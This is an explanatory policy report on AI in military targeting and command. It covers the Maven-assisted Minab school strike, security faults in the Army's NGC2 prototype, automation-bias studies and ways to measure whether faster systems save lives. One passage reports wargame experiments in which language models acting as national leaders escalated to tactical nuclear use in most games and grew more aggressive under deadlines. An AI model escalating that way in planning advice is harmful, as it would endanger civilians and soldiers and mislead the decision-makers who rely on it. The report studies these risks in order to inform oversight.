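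The Minab school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a military compound. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that Maven had helped cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that nobody from the civilian-harm teams reviewed the site.

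According to Hindustan Times, Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. Livingstone reported in March that former officials had also blamed people instead of AI. The retired general David Petraeus, who did not take part in the inquiry, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, a finding the White House rejected. That finding concerns the attack's legality and does not settle how Maven was used.

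Outdated information can lead the military to hit the wrong target even without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after intelligence staff used outdated maps and databases. Reviewers might therefore have missed the error in Minab even with a slower process, although they would have had more time to look at recent imagery, which showed a playground.

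If the officials' account is right, the staff relied on a check that the vendor did not think it had promised. A requirement could have closed that gap, for example by making the system show the date of the newest image beside every target and block approval when the record was older than an agreed limit. After the strike, Palantir added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tools had already found anomalies. The company could probably have built them earlier if a customer had asked.

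### The Army's command prototype

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2) gives commanders and soldiers one shared picture of the battlefield. In July 2025 the Army gave a team led by Anduril an other transaction agreement to develop a prototype (U.S. Army, *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*, 2025). The agreement was worth $100 million, and Anduril said it had the system working in a field test eight weeks after the award.

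Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, called it "very high risk" in an internal memo on 5 September. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters report, states that any authorised user could open all the applications and data, whatever their clearance, and that the system kept no log of what they did. Some applications from outside companies had not been through the Army's security assessment. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities still to be assessed.

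Anduril replied that the memo was an "outdated snapshot" and that it had dealt with the problems in the normal course of development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, which does not contradict the complaints about access and other companies' applications. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the memo had helped the Army rank and reduce the vulnerabilities. He said many had been fixed within days or weeks, though one application still had some (Stone, 2025, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*).

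Later tests suggest that the system has improved. In July 2026 about 10,000 soldiers used it in a mock battle in the Mojave Desert. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that every application now goes through code scans and a risk assessment before it enters service. Monitoring software detected one application behaving oddly and isolated it automatically. Some soldiers lost access when connections failed, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use their tablets.

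Early fielding exposed some faults. Soldiers in moving vehicles had to type long passwords while wearing combat gloves, a problem an engineer at a desk might never have noticed. Commanders made the vendors redesign the log-in.

An official found the security faults by examining the system, which he could have done before any soldier used it. *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) reports that he also saw a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", so haste probably created these faults, or at least let them into the prototype. Repairing the prototype cost far less than repairing a system already used by 11 divisions would have. But without logs, the Army could not be sure that nobody had misused the data before the repair.

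The Army declared the system ready to expand on 29 July, although the general whose division tested it called it "functional but not optimized", according to DVIDS's *Army leaders*. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that some parts might not go forward. In August, auditors found that the Army had not estimated the system's lifetime cost or set a detailed schedule for which units would receive it. Equipping one division costs over $1 billion, according to MeriTalk's *GAO*. In October, the Army awarded Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years (Lawrence, 2026). A vendor could reasonably conclude that it is profitable to work quickly and fix faults later.

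Most of the performance information that the Army and Anduril have published is about speed. Anduril described a live-fire exercise in which crews using its software fired in seconds while crews with older equipment struggled with delays. A buyer would also want to know how many of the 26 missions directed fire to the correct location.

### Language models in planning

A planner might ask a language model to compare options or predict how an enemy will respond. In her report on the Senate's disclosure bill, Vincent mentions research suggesting that models acting as military decision-makers tend to escalate rapidly when time is short.

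In an experiment reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model ever chose to surrender. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

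The game had no human players, so it cannot show whether people would have done better under the same rules. Max Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison in an earlier experiment, *Human vs. Machine* (2024). They gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the same teams. The models, which are now old, broadly agreed with the experts on many choices, but their responses could be more aggressive and changed significantly with details of the scenario.

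In both experiments the models made the decisions, but people using a planning assistant can ignore its advice. The risk to a real operation therefore also depends on how readily they accept bad advice.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, a 2024 paper by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, reports two experiments with 558 people. Participants briefly saw images of enemies and allies, decided whether a person in one of them was an enemy, and then heard an AI's opinion. They could change their minds before choosing whether to fire a simulated drone's missile. The AI's advice was random, but participants usually deferred to it when it disagreed with them, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. They were not soldiers, and trained analysts might defer less often.

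In the 2024 study *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew very little about AI tended to distrust it, and those who knew slightly more relied on it too much. This overreliance declined among people with greater knowledge. A short introductory course might therefore make some users more likely to trust AI too much.

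A reviewer who is right 70% of the time when working alone should usually accept a machine's advice if it is right 90% of the time. But a reviewer who always accepts the advice catches none of the machine's errors, so the army should not count that person as a safeguard. The army could measure how many errors reviewers catch by slipping known false targets into the daily list, much as airports insert images of fake weapons to test X-ray screeners. If reviewers approved 12 of 20 planted errors, commanders would know that review was catching less than half.

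### The military case for speed

Dan Driscoll, the Army secretary, argues that the side that senses, decides and fires fastest will win. The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* describes the goal as human decisions "at machine speed". A launcher may move within minutes of firing, so even a perfectly accurate recommendation is useless if it arrives an hour later, and the launcher may fire again.

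Two incidents in the Persian Gulf show the dangers of reacting too slowly and of misreading data under pressure. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark. The crew did not use the ship's defences in time, and 37 sailors died. Faster decision support might have saved them. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew thought they were under attack and had minutes to decide. The ship's computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but under that pressure some of the crew misread the data and believed the aircraft was descending towards them.

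A more recent but less clear case is the Iranian drone strike that killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait on 1 March 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), an Associated Press report on the Army's inquiry, radar did not detect the drone and no alarm sounded. The soldiers had left their bunkers about 20 minutes earlier after an all-clear. The inquiry concluded that the Army had made every effort to protect them, but survivors say the building was poorly fortified. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that some families were frustrated by a lack of accountability.

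The deaths are better evidence for improving detection than for speeding up decisions, because faster decisions could not have stopped a drone that nobody had detected. A false alarm at such a base means soldiers spend some time in a bunker, while a miss can kill them, so a defensive warning system should probably have a lower threshold than one that selects targets for attack. Soldiers would still learn to ignore a system that raised too many false alarms.

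### Evidence that would show a net gain

A faster system with a lower error rate can still cause more deaths than it prevents. Suppose the old process leads to 1,000 strikes a month, of which 4% hit the wrong target, and the new one leads to 4,000, of which 2% do. Wrong strikes have risen from 40 to 80. The new system saves lives overall only if the 2,960 additional correct strikes prevent more deaths than the 40 additional wrong ones cause. Destroying launchers that were about to fire might easily prevent that many, while destroying empty warehouses would not.

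The Army could measure part of this in exercises like the one in the Mojave, where it can know every vehicle's position. It could randomly assign battalions to the new or old system, add civilian vehicles and a few outdated database entries, and count correct decisions, misses, false positives and minutes lost. It could also estimate how many of its own soldiers would have died waiting for a decision, the figure supporters of speed most need to make their case.

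Exercises cannot fully reproduce a war, so the military would also have to check real strikes. Reviewers from outside the unit that fired could examine a random sample. If they found six errors in 300 strikes, the true rate would probably be between about 1% and 4%. They could also trace each error to the sensor, the software, the database or the original reviewer, so the Pentagon would know whether to demand a better model from the vendor or correct its own records.
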